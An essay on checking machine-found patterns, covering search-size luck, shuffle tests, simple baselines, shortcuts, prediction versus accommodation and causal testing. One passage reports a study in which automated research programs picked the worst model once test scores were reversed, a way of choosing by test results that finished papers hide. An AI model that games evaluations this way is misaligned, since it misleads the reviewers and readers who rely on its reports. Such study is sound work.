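Reporting the best of ten test scores inflates the result because the best one was partly lucky. A search over thousands of candidates is far more likely to turn up a high score by luck.

Suppose a program has 50 observations of an outcome and 10,000 candidate variables, all unrelated to it. If the values are normally distributed, the square of each variable's correlation with the outcome follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, where n is the number of observations, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes. For n = 50, a given variable has about one chance in 13,000 of a correlation above 0.53 or below −0.53. With 10,000 variables, the chance that at least one has a correlation that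 strong is slightly better than even.

The next table shows the strongest correlation, positive or negative, that a search finds in 50 observations when every candidate is unrelated to the outcome and to the other candidates.

| Candidates tried | Typical best correlation | Level that 5% of searches exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

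Because the selected variable is unrelated to the outcome, its expected correlation in 50 fresh observations is zero. The observed correlation will fall between −0.28 and 0.28 95% of the time.

The table also shows why a report has to state how many candidates the program tried. A correlation of 0.55 is good evidence of a real pattern if the program tried 100 candidates but unremarkable if it tried 10,000, and the published graph could be the same in both cases.

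Real variables are rarely independent or normally distributed, and a program may search over formulas instead of single variables. Shuffling the outcome handles these complications without any formula:

1. Run the search on the real data and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the outcome values among the cases. This breaks any link between the outcome and the variables, but leaves the variables' links with one another intact.
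3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled data, including every choice of variables and settings, and record the best score.
4. Do this 999 times, and count how often the shuffled data give a score at least as good as the real one.

If the real search found a correlation of 0.55 among 10,000 candidates, about 300 of the 999 shuffled searches would match or beat it. Adding one to both numbers to count the real search gives a probability of about 0.30, so the finding could easily be luck. A common mistake is to shuffle the outcome but recalculate only the winning variable's correlation. Fewer than one shuffle in 25,000 would then reach 0.55, and the finding would look almost certain.

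In *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015), Fan, Shao and Zhou used a standard method to choose 25 of 47,292 measurements of gene activity in 90 people to predict the activity of one further gene. The fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. They then simulated random noise to estimate the best fit that chance alone would allow. With only 23 measurements, that fit typically had a correlation of 0.99, higher than the 0.92 from the real data. The largest model that beat chance used three measurements, and its correlation of 0.701 was just above 0.690, the level that chance exceeds 10% of the time. This standard is severe because it compares the method's choice with the best possible choice for random data, which the method might not have found. Shuffling the outcome and rerunning the same method would be a fairer comparison.

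The shuffling test works only if the cases are interchangeable, so in the EEG data a researcher would have to shuffle diagnoses between people, not between ten-second pieces. The test also checks only whether chance could explain the pattern. In the invented study of 1,000 people, the correlation between having the disease and having M above the threshold is 0.70, while the best of 3,000 unrelated proteins would typically reach about 0.12. M would therefore pass easily, even if the difference came from the freezers.

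Automated research systems can make the number of attempts hard to see. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two programs that plan a machine-learning study, run it and write the paper. From each of 20 projects they took five versions of the study, ranked by how well the models did on training data and on validation data, which are set aside for choosing between models. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst version appeared to do best on the test. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst version in 49% of trials after the reversal and in none before it. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10% of trials, up from 1%.

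The finished paper seldom reveals such choices. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw. From the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the programs' logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The two programs are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may choose more carefully, but any program that tries more candidates is more likely to find a pattern by chance. The count of candidates should include abandoned runs and every variable, formula, subgroup and setting the program tried. With the code, a reviewer can also repeat the search on shuffled outcomes. If a person steered the search, nobody can repeat it exactly, so fresh data are the safer test.

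### Comparing the model with a simple one

A model can beat chance and still add nothing to what scientists already know. In 2018 DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast where aftershocks occur (*Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*). They divided the rock around each earthquake into cells 5 km across and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in each cell. The network received the absolute values of the six components of this change and the negatives of those values.

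The network had 13,451 adjustable parameters and scored an AUC of 0.849 on earthquakes kept out of training. Coulomb stress change, the most widely used measure of whether an earthquake has brought nearby faults closer to slipping, had an AUC of 0.583. DeVries and colleagues also compared the network's score with its scores on randomly placed aftershocks. The network did clearly better on the real aftershocks in most of the 57 test cases.

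In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) matched this score with logistic regression, which reached an AUC of 0.85. The model's only input was the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components, so it had two adjustable numbers. DeVries and colleagues had already reported an AUC of about 0.847 for each of two single stress measures, but they emphasised the comparison with Coulomb stress.

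Mignan and Broccardo then left stress out altogether. They used only the distance r from the cell to the rupture and the average slip d, which is how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other. With both in metres, the model is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d.

These three fitted numbers gave an AUC of 0.86. For a slip of 1 metre, P falls to 0.5 at about 24 km from the rupture. Since 1.16 is half of 2.32, this distance grows with the square root of the slip, so a slip of 4 metres doubles it to about 49 km. (P ranks the cells but is not a realistic probability, as only about 5% of the cells with P above 0.5 had an aftershock.)

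The simple model also showed that the network had mostly recovered a pattern seismologists already knew, in which aftershocks cluster around the rupture and become rarer with distance. An earthquake pushes some of the surrounding rock towards slipping and relieves the stress elsewhere. As Mignan and Broccardo (2019) explain in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, using absolute values discards this information about direction. This leaves mainly the distance from the rupture and the amount of slip.

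DeVries and colleagues described their result as physical insight because three stress measures each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the network's forecast for an idealised earthquake. But a model that doesn't use stress scores just as well, so the network's accuracy isn't evidence that these measures control aftershocks. This doesn't rule them out, since stress changes also weaken with distance. The comparison covers only one network, from 2018, so it doesn't show what later ones can do.

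The baseline has to include what is already known about the system. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 papers that used neural networks to predict earthquakes and found that only 47% compared the network with any baseline. Most of those used another machine-learning method as the baseline, and some of the rest used a model that assumes earthquakes occur independently. Earthquakes are known to cluster, so a network can outperform such a model just by learning that they do.

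They also simulated earthquakes with no warning signs before the large ones. A rule that used only counts of recent small and large earthquakes still scored up to 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no skill and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore get a respectable score when there are no warning signs to detect, though this doesn't prove that the published networks were no better than the rule.

### Shortcuts

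A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the outcome in the available data for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as the surgical ink in photographs of suspicious moles. In medical images, the hospital where the image was taken can be a shortcut. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 2018 pneumonia study by John Zech and colleagues as an example of a biased test sample.

Zech's team trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. The network detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.931 on other images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University.

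About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Hospitals use different scanners and image processing, and their staff place different metal markers on the images. Zech's team found that a network could identify which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, would have an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined images but would be useless within any one hospital.

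A lower score at a new hospital could have other causes, such as a different mix of patients. Zech's team therefore selected training images to vary how common pneumonia was in each of the two original hospital systems. When it was equally common in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on images from the original systems. When it was ten times as common in one as in the other, the score on the original systems rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network had been using the hospital as a clue.

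The other checks can easily miss a shortcut. A random split puts images from both hospitals in the test set, so the shortcut works there too. The shuffling test doesn't detect it either, because the link between hospital and pneumonia in these data isn't due to chance. A baseline will reveal it, but only if that baseline is a model given nothing except the suspected shortcut, such as the hospital, the scanner, the date or the freezer. If that model does nearly as well as the full one, the full model's score is weak evidence that it detects the disease. A shortcut that nobody suspects will go unnoticed until the model is run on data without it.

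### Real but unexplained

Passing these checks is good evidence that a pattern exists in the population the data came from, and that known sources of error don't account for it. For M, the pattern is that people with the disease have more of the protein in their blood. That would be true whether M causes the disease, the disease releases M, or smoking leads to both, so the checks can't distinguish these explanations.

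It is well established that aftershocks become less frequent with distance from the rupture, and Mignan and Broccardo's formula summarises this decline in three numbers. Seismologists have disagreed about what the decline shows. Karen Felzer and Emily Brodsky argued in 2006 that it indicates that passing seismic waves trigger aftershocks. Keith Richards-Dinger, Ross Stein and Shinji Toda argued in 2010 that it does not indicate this.

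## Testing on cases the model was not fitted to

Anyone can draw a parabola through three measurements, so the fit to those three is no evidence that the curve is right. A fourth measurement that lands on the same curve is some evidence. Philosophers call the fit to the first three accommodation, because those measurements were used to build the model, and they call the match with the fourth a novel prediction. They have argued since the 1840s about how much more strongly a novel prediction supports a model, and the answer affects how much a high test score counts in favor of a trained network.

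### Whewell and Mill

William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, held that a hypothesis must do more than fit the facts already known. In *Novum organon renovatum* (1858), he described two kinds of success with new facts. The first is predicting new cases of the same kind. Astronomers who thought that the planets moved on epicycles, circles that ride on other circles, predicted eclipses correctly. The second, which Whewell considered much stronger evidence, is explaining facts of a different kind. He called this the consilience of inductions. For example, Newton's law of gravitation accounts for both the planets' orbits and the precession of the equinoxes, a slow turning of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated to them.

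Whewell knew that epicycles predicted eclipses accurately even though they described the heavens poorly. He made a stronger claim for consilience than for successful prediction, calling it a test "which has never yet been produced in favour of falsehood".

John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. His main example was light. Physicists of the time took light to be a vibration in an elastic fluid, the ether, and predicted that two beams could meet and produce darkness. Experiments confirmed this. Mill replied that if light obeys the laws of a vibrating fluid in many respects, it is not strange that it obeys them in one more. He argued that even twenty such successes would show only that the laws of light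 partly agree with those of a vibrating fluid, not that the fluid exists.

Physicists later abandoned the ether and kept the mathematics of waves. As Mill argued, the theory's successful predictions had not proved that the ether existed. But Whewell was right that the predictions had not succeeded by luck, and they were good evidence for the mathematics that produced them.

### What makes a result new

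The simplest test of whether a result is new is its date. Imre Lakatos held in 1970 that a fact is a novel success for a theory only if nobody knew it when the author constructed the theory. Critics objected that the date of an observation has nothing to do with how well it supports a theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference in 1915. This success was not novel by Lakatos's rule, yet many physicists count it among the theory's best.

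Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that whether evidence is novel depends on how the author built the theory. In the version most philosophers now use, evidence is novel if the author did not use it to build the theory, even if everyone already knew it. Whether the author used the evidence is harder to check than a date, and Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, note that historians still disagree about the Mercury case.

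Roger White described the distinction in similar terms in 2003. When a fact follows from a theory, the theory accommodates the fact if its author designed it to yield that fact, and predicts the fact otherwise. White compares the theorist to an archer, whose hit is evidence of good aim unless someone painted the target around the arrow afterwards.

Patrick Maher's coin example shows why it seems to matter whether results were predicted or already known. One person watches 99 tosses, writes them down, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Only the second person gives us a reason to bet on heads. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so this person almost certainly has a method that works.

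Marc Lange then changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Now the two people are about equally convincing, because anyone can see the pattern. This suggests that the history matters only as a clue to whether something connects the cases, and that people need the clue most when they can't see the connection for themselves. John Maynard Keynes had similarly argued in 1921 that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other reasons for it, and that those reasons, rather than its date, make the hypothesis stronger.

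### When accommodation is harmless

Accommodation can be good evidence. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give the example of a woman who measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. The measurement supports her conclusion even though she used it to reach that conclusion. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern.

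One such guard is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which estimates how accurately a family of curves will predict new data. In the form that Hitchcock and Sober use, the score is

log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable constants, and a higher score is better. Suppose the true relation is a straight line, and a researcher has 20 measurements whose noise has a variance of 1. The table compares a straight line with a ninth-degree polynomial. (The scores leave out a term that is the same for both.)

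| | Straight line | Ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable constants | 2 | 10 |
| Expected total squared error on the 20 measurements | 18 | 10 |
| Expected AIC score | −11 | −15 |
| Expected total squared error on 20 new measurements at the same points | 22 | 30 |

The polynomial fits the data better but predicts worse, and the AIC detects this without any new measurements.

Hitchcock and Sober then imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds a theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest. Annie waits for all the data before building hers. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's success gives no extra reason to believe it. The same is true if their theories differ but a reader can calculate and compare their AIC scores. Penny's success matters when the reader doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists chose them, because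 it is then evidence that she did not overfit. The reader has no such evidence about Annie.

Readers of a paper based on automated search are often in that last position. The published formula may contain only two constants, but if the program tried a million forms before choosing it, k = 2 greatly understates how freely the search could adapt to the noise. A neural network can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well, which specialists call benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) argues that modellers use simplicity as a stand-in for how well the evidence supports a model, and that no general method can measure that support. The number of adjustable values in a network is therefore a poor guide to whether it has overfitted, and its results on new cases are the main evidence.

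A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to obtain it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodated data, which a theory was built to fit, are less likely than predicted data to be manipulated or fabricated. This is a good reason to have someone else collect the test data, in addition to recording the prediction in advance.

A curve that does not overfit may still only describe a pattern without explaining it, as Kepler's third law does. Douglas and Magnus distinguish phenomena, the stable patterns behind noisy measurements, from the theories that explain them. They point out that Hitchcock and Sober's examples concern only inferring phenomena from data.

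### Whether trained networks predict

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) apply White's definitions to machine learning. They call a network's correct output an accommodation if training selected the network to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise.

Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct output on an unseen input is not always a prediction. They hold that training selects a network for the patterns in its inputs, not for the individual inputs. If a new image contains only patterns that were in the training images, labelling it correctly is still an accommodation.

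Their example is a network that looks for metastases, cancer that has spread, in small images of lymph node tissue. They used ten slides from each of two Dutch hospitals, which prepare and stain tissue differently, and trained the network on one hospital's slides. On two slides held back from that hospital, its AUC was 0.98. On 34,904 images from the other hospital, it was 0.94. (Both figures are averages over five training runs.)

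Images from the second hospital have the same patterns marking metastases as the training images, but they also have patterns from the hospital's own staining. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore class a correct output on these images as part accommodation and part prediction. A pure prediction would require an image that shares no patterns with the training data, and the network could classify such an image correctly only by luck.

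They measure the mixture with a prediction score, S:

1. Take the 512 numbers that encode an image in the network's last layer before the output, and rescale the list to length 1.
2. Find the k training images whose lists are nearest to it.
3. Average the k distances and divide by √2, the largest distance possible in this network.

A score of 0 means the image coincides with training images inside the network, and 1 means its list is at right angles to those of all k neighbours. With k = 10, the median score was 0.11 for images the network labelled correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. If all ten neighbours were equally far away, these scores would correspond to angles of about 9 and 15 degrees. Of the correctly labelled images, 90% scored below 0.21, and the highest score was 0.36. The network was also less confident about correctly labelled images with higher scores (the rank correlation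 was −0.85 with k = 100).

Pizzochero and Ratti then tested ESM-2, a network with 650 million adjustable numbers. It learned from tens of millions of protein sequences to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein chain. They chose 300 proteins that entered a public database in 2026, about five years after ESM-2's training data ended, and hid 15% of each chain. ESM-2 filled in 5,583 amino acids correctly, with a median score of 0.17 for k = 10. The full training data were too large to compare, so they used a random sample of 10,000 sequences. They treat this median as an upper bound because more sequences could only bring the nearest neighbours closer.

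They conclude that most successful outputs of machine-learning models are largely accommodation, and that networks tend to fail where they would have to predict.

### What the prediction score measures

The score is hard to interpret because accommodation does not score 0. Pizzochero and Ratti also calculated it for correct outputs on held-back images from the training hospital, which they consider as close to pure accommodation as real cases get. The median was 0.10 with k = 1 and 0.18 with k = 1,000, compared with 0.10 and 0.19 for the second hospital. They take the similarity as further support for their view, but it may also mean that the score is barely sensitive to a change of hospital, even though the AUC fell. They say the score is only for comparing outputs, in which case it can't show that accommodation makes up most of any output.

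Distance inside the network depends on how the network encodes two images, which may differ from how alike the images are. A perfect detector that ignored staining would place images from any new hospital among the training images, so they would all score low. But a detector that ignored some important feature of the tissue could also give low scores, and it would be wrong about many of the images.

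The score and the network's confidence are linked partly by construction, because both are calculated from the same 512 numbers. Training has grouped the images with metastases into one dense region and those without into another. An image between these regions is both far from its neighbours and close to the border between the two labels.

The protein result has a similar weakness. When Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the calculation with just 500 sequences for comparison, the median rose only to 0.20. Very few of 500 sequences drawn at random from tens of millions are likely to be close relatives of a given protein, so ESM-2 may simply encode most proteins in similar ways. Calling 0.17 low requires knowing the score of a protein unlike anything in the training data.

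Pizzochero and Ratti consider the broader objection that if shared patterns make a result an accommodation, science has hardly any predictions left. General relativity, for example, would have accommodated the bending of starlight by the Sun, because the bending depends on gravity and Einstein already had data on gravity. They answer that Einstein's theory had to fit the data and also satisfy principles such as the equivalence principle, by which gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. The constraints on a machine-learning model are generic, so nearly everything in its outputs comes from its training data.

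This distinction is real but less sharp than they suggest. The equivalence principle itself has experimental support, since different bodies fall at the same rate. Some programs also contain principles from their field. Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the program that recovered the law of gravitation, so by this reasoning its results for new orbits would be partly predictions. The prediction score would not reflect this, because it depends only on distances to the training data.

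Their advice on testing a network does not depend on the score. They argue that confidence in a network should rise when it continues to succeed after the inputs change. A correct output at the second hospital is better evidence than one at the first, because a network that relied on the first hospital's staining would probably fail at the second.

### An order of tests

We can rank tests by the same reasoning. Mario Alai has proposed that a success counts for more the less likely it was beforehand and the more it differs in kind from the data used to build the theory. The table lists four tests from easiest to most demanding, using the hypothetical blood marker M as an example.

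| Test | Example | What a pass adds |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | People from the same study whose samples the search never used | The search did not just fit the quirks of its own sample |
| New site | A hospital with its own patients, freezers and staff | The pattern does not depend on one hospital's procedures |
| New range of values | People with higher levels of M than anyone in the study | The relation keeps its form beyond the original data |
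| New kind of phenomenon | White blood cells in tissue from people with high M | The account covers something other than the relation it came from |

Testing starts with held-out cases because researchers already have them. But *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) points out that the success rate on a test set is only the simplest statistical estimate of future success, and that future data may not follow the same distribution. If the data come from several hospitals, researchers can get a better estimate by training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. Testing at only one new site is limited because that site may happen to resemble those used for training.

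A pendulum shows why the range of the test cases matters. For small swings, the period depends almost entirely on the pendulum's length. If a program fits a formula to swings of up to 10 degrees either side of vertical, the formula can ignore the size of the swing and be off by at most about 0.2%. At 90 degrees, the true period is 18% longer than the formula gives. Testing on held-out swings of up to 10 degrees, or on small swings in another laboratory, would never reveal this error. Researchers can often test a formula outside its fitted range with data they already have, by training on the lower four-fifths of the values and testing on the top fifth. A formula that fails this test can still be useful below the values where it fails.

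Researchers can't apply the last test to most predictive models. A network that estimates disease risk from protein levels, for example, has no output for anything else. But if M lets white blood cells into the tissue, then tissue from people with high M should contain more of these cells even before they fall ill. If it does, the account has passed a test that doesn't apply to the correlation alone, which implies nothing about these cells. The result could still be due to a common cause, so researchers also have to change M in an experiment.

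### A rule for the planets' distances

The Titius–Bode rule passed two tests on new cases and then failed. Johann Titius published it in 1766, and Johann Bode made it widely known a few years later. It gives a planet's distance from the Sun, in astronomical units, as

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury needs an exception. Continuing the sequence with n = −1 would give 0.55, so astronomers left out the second term and got 0.4.

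| Body | Discovered | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Known before the rule | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | Known before the rule | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | Known before the rule | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | Known before the rule | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (n = 3) | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | Known before the rule | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | Known before the rule | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Uranus (n = 6) | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
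| Neptune (n = 7) | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The rule's fit to six planets was weak evidence because it had three constants, an exception for Mercury and an empty place at n = 3. Uranus and Ceres were much better evidence. Each of the six known planets after Mercury was between 1.4 and 3.4 times as far from the Sun as the one before. If Uranus could have been anywhere in that range beyond Saturn, with equal ratios equally likely, a rough calculation gives it about one chance in 20 of coming as close to the rule as it did. If Ceres could have been anywhere between Mars and Jupiter, it had about one chance in 60. The chance of both was about one in 1,200.

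Neptune turned out to be 22% closer to the Sun than the rule required. The figure of one in 1,200 came from comparing the rule only with chance, which left other explanations open. Planets that are too close together disturb each other's orbits, so the gaps in a stable system tend to widen with distance from the Sun. A rule based on doubling could therefore be roughly right for several planets without being a law. Because nobody knew why the distances should double, astronomers could not say where the doubling should stop.

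The rule also contributed to Neptune's discovery. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each used it to make a first estimate of the distance of an unseen planet that was disturbing Uranus. Their final distances were still much too large, but both men compensated by giving the planet too much mass and too elongated an orbit. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics cite the assumptions in these calculations as an example of false claims producing successful novel predictions.

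### Balmer's formula and Bohr's atom

Balmer's formula did not fail in this way. Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, which appear as lines in its spectrum. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the four lines then best known:

λ = B × n²/(n² − 4), with B = 364.56 nanometres.

| n | Formula (nm) | Measured (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
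| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

For n = 7 the formula gives 396.97 nanometres. Balmer then learned from a colleague that astronomers had already measured this line and several more in starlight, and the measurements fitted the formula. The lines counted as new under Zahar's rule, because Balmer had not used them to devise the formula, but not under Lakatos's, because they were already known. By 1913 astronomers had found 33 lines of the series.

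The formula also held over a new range. It is equivalent to

1/λ = R × (1/m² − 1/n²), with m = 2 and R = 4/B.

Setting m to 1 gives lines in the ultraviolet, and setting it to 3 gives lines in the infrared, starting at 1,875 nanometres. Theodore Lyman and Friedrich Paschen found lines of both series between 1906 and 1908.

Carl Hempel later asked whether the additional lines would have supported the formula just as strongly if Balmer had used them to find it. By Hitchcock and Sober's reasoning they would, because anyone can see that the formula has a single fitted constant and check it against all 33 lines. If a modern search program had found the formula from the first four lines, Pizzochero and Ratti would presumably say that it accommodated the other 29, since those lines follow the same pattern. That seems a harsh description of such a success, but it fits in one respect, because the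 new lines showed that the pattern continued but not what caused it.

Niels Bohr gave a reason in 1913. In a simplified form of his argument, one electron with charge e and mass mₑ circles a nucleus with charge Ze. For hydrogen, Z is 1.

1. Electric attraction keeps the electron in its circle, so mₑv²/r = Ze²/4πε₀r², where v is its speed and r the radius.
2. Bohr assumed that only certain orbits are possible, those for which mₑvr = nh/2π, where h is Planck's constant and n is a whole number.
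3. Together these give v = Ze²/2ε₀nh. The electron's total energy is minus its kinetic energy, so Eₙ = −Z²mₑe⁴/8ε₀²h²n².
4. When the electron drops from orbit n to orbit m, the atom gives off the lost energy as light with energy hc/λ, where c is the speed of light.

The result is

1/λ = Z²R × (1/m² − 1/n²), with R = mₑe⁴/8ε₀²h³c.

For hydrogen and m = 2, this is Balmer's formula, with its constant B equal to 4/R, or 364.5 nanometres with modern values. The values available in 1913 were less exact, and Bohr's result for R was about 6% below the measured one. But physicists had obtained the charge, the mass and Planck's constant from other experiments, so Bohr did not need to fit any number to the hydrogen lines. The philosopher John Worrall argues that data matching a constant fixed elsewhere support the theory itself, while data used to set a theory's free constant support the resulting version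 only for someone who already has reason to accept the general theory.

Bohr's formula also predicts how the spectrum changes with a different nucleus. A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons has Z = 2, so 1/λ should be four times as large for each pair of orbits. The spectrum of the star Zeta Puppis has a line near 541 nanometres that astronomers had attributed to hydrogen, but it fits Balmer's formula only if n is 3.5. Bohr's formula gives this line for ionised helium when the electron drops from the seventh orbit to the fourth. Evan Evans soon produced a related line at 468.6 nanometres in helium that showed no hydrogen lines.

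The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016, not 4. Bohr replied that the nucleus also moves a little, and that a hydrogen nucleus moves more than a helium nucleus because it is lighter. Correcting for this motion gives 4.0016 without adding an adjustable constant.

Bohr's model was still wrong about the orbits. It could not account for the spectrum of ordinary helium, which has two electrons, and in the 1920s quantum mechanics replaced the circular orbits but kept the formula for the energy levels. Whewell's claim that consilience never favours a false hypothesis was therefore too strong. As with light and the ether, the successes supported only part of the theory. They were good evidence for how the wavelengths depend on the electron's charge and mass, Planck's constant and the nucleus, but not for circular orbits.

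## Testing by changing the system

A model can pass every test on new cases and still mislead someone who acts on it, because those cases usually come from a system that nobody has changed. This nearly happened in a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's programs, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

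Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) why the rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average. Suppose 5% of them die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, compared with 11% of other patients. A model trained on hospital records will correctly predict the 5% death rate, but a doctor who sends asthma patients home because of this prediction will raise their death rate to 20%.

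The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers judged them too risky to try on patients. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could read them to check for others like it.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. On 4,352 patients kept out of training, it had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression, but it also predicted a lower risk of death for asthma patients. Testing on the held-out patients could not expose the problem because hospitals had treated them the same way as the training patients. None of the 46 variables recorded treatment, so fitting the model could not identify the real reason for the lower risk. A history of chest pain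 and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

Whether such a model needs correcting depends on its use. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called it a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under existing practice, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. To repair it, a researcher can set the weight for asthma to zero or make it positive, but the records contain little evidence about the right value because so few asthma patients went without intensive care.

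### Choosing what to change

Like any other test, an experiment is useful only if the rival explanations predict different results. No amount of observation can distinguish the three models that produce the same correlation of 0.6 between X and Y. An experimenter could set either variable to 2 and measure the other.

| Model | Mean Y after setting X to 2 | Mean X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|
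| X causes Y | 1.2 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0 | 1.2 |
| Z causes both | 0 | 0 |

Setting X is the right experiment for someone who only needs to know whether X causes Y. If Y doesn't change, the experimenter has ruled out the first model, in which X causes Y, but must set Y to choose between the other two.

The size of the change matters too. Y has a standard deviation of at most 1 in these experiments, so the average of 25 cases has a standard error of at most 0.2, and a difference of 1.2 is easy to see. If the experimenter sets X to only 0.2, the expected difference shrinks to 0.12, and measuring it equally well takes 2,500 cases. Setting X to its usual average of 0 leaves the mean of Y at 0 under all three models. (Y would then vary less if X causes it, but an experimenter who compared only the means would miss this.)

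When researchers intervene on X to test whether it causes Y, they should measure both X and Y afterward. If Y stays the same, X may not be a cause, but the intervention may also have failed to change X, or another part of the system may have compensated.

The most direct experiment is sometimes unethical. To test whether asthma itself protects pneumonia patients, researchers could give some asthma patients ordinary care and count the deaths, but no ethics committee should allow this. They could instead offer immediate intensive care to a random selection of patients without asthma who would normally wait for it. If fast, aggressive care is what saves asthma patients, it should probably save some of these patients too. This evidence would be less direct because the care may work differently in people without asthma, but nobody would lose treatment they would otherwise get.

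### When nobody can intervene

Researchers often can't run an experiment, but they may have data from places or periods with different conditions. A causal relation should hold under many of these conditions, whereas a correlation that arises in some other way often changes.

Suppose that X₁ is a person's exposure to some pollutant, Y is the severity of a disease it causes, and X₂ is the blood level of a protein that diseased tissue releases. All three are measured from their averages, and

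Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 1, so Y has a variance of 2. At hospital A the blood test is fairly precise, and the noise in X₂ has a variance of 0.5, so X₂ has a variance of 2.5.

The slope of a regression of Y on one variable is their covariance divided by the variable's variance, which is 1/1 = 1 for the exposure, X₁, and 2/2.5 = 0.80 for the protein, X₂. The R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which is 1/(1 × 2) = 0.50 for X₁ and 4/(2.5 × 2) = 0.80 for X₂. A search for the best single predictor therefore picks the protein, which is an effect of the disease. Filtering the protein out of the blood would not help the patients, while reducing their exposure by one unit would reduce the severity by one unit.

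Hospital B uses a cruder blood test, so the noise in X₂ has a variance of 4. This raises the variance of X₂ to 6, so its slope falls to 2/6 = 0.33, and its R² also falls to 0.33. X₁ still has a slope of 1 and an R² of 0.50. The disease is the same at both hospitals, but anyone who used Hospital A's equation for X₂ at Hospital B would overestimate how strongly a high protein level indicates severe disease.

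Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this idea into a procedure in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They call each set of conditions an environment. An environment can be an experiment, a hospital or a period of time, and the researcher doesn't have to know what differs between environments.

1. Divide the data into environments.
2. Choose a set of candidate variables and fit a regression of Y on them. The empty set, which uses no variables, also counts.
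3. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment. Reject the set if they differ by more than chance would explain, usually at the 5% level.
4. Repeat this for every possible set.
5. Report only the variables that belong to every set that survived.

The last step makes the procedure conservative. If its assumptions hold, the true set of direct causes is invariant, so the test wrongly rejects that set at most 5% of the time. Whenever the test keeps the true set, every variable in the answer belongs to it. The chance of naming even one false cause is therefore at most 5%, however many sets the program tries, whereas an ordinary search has no such guarantee.

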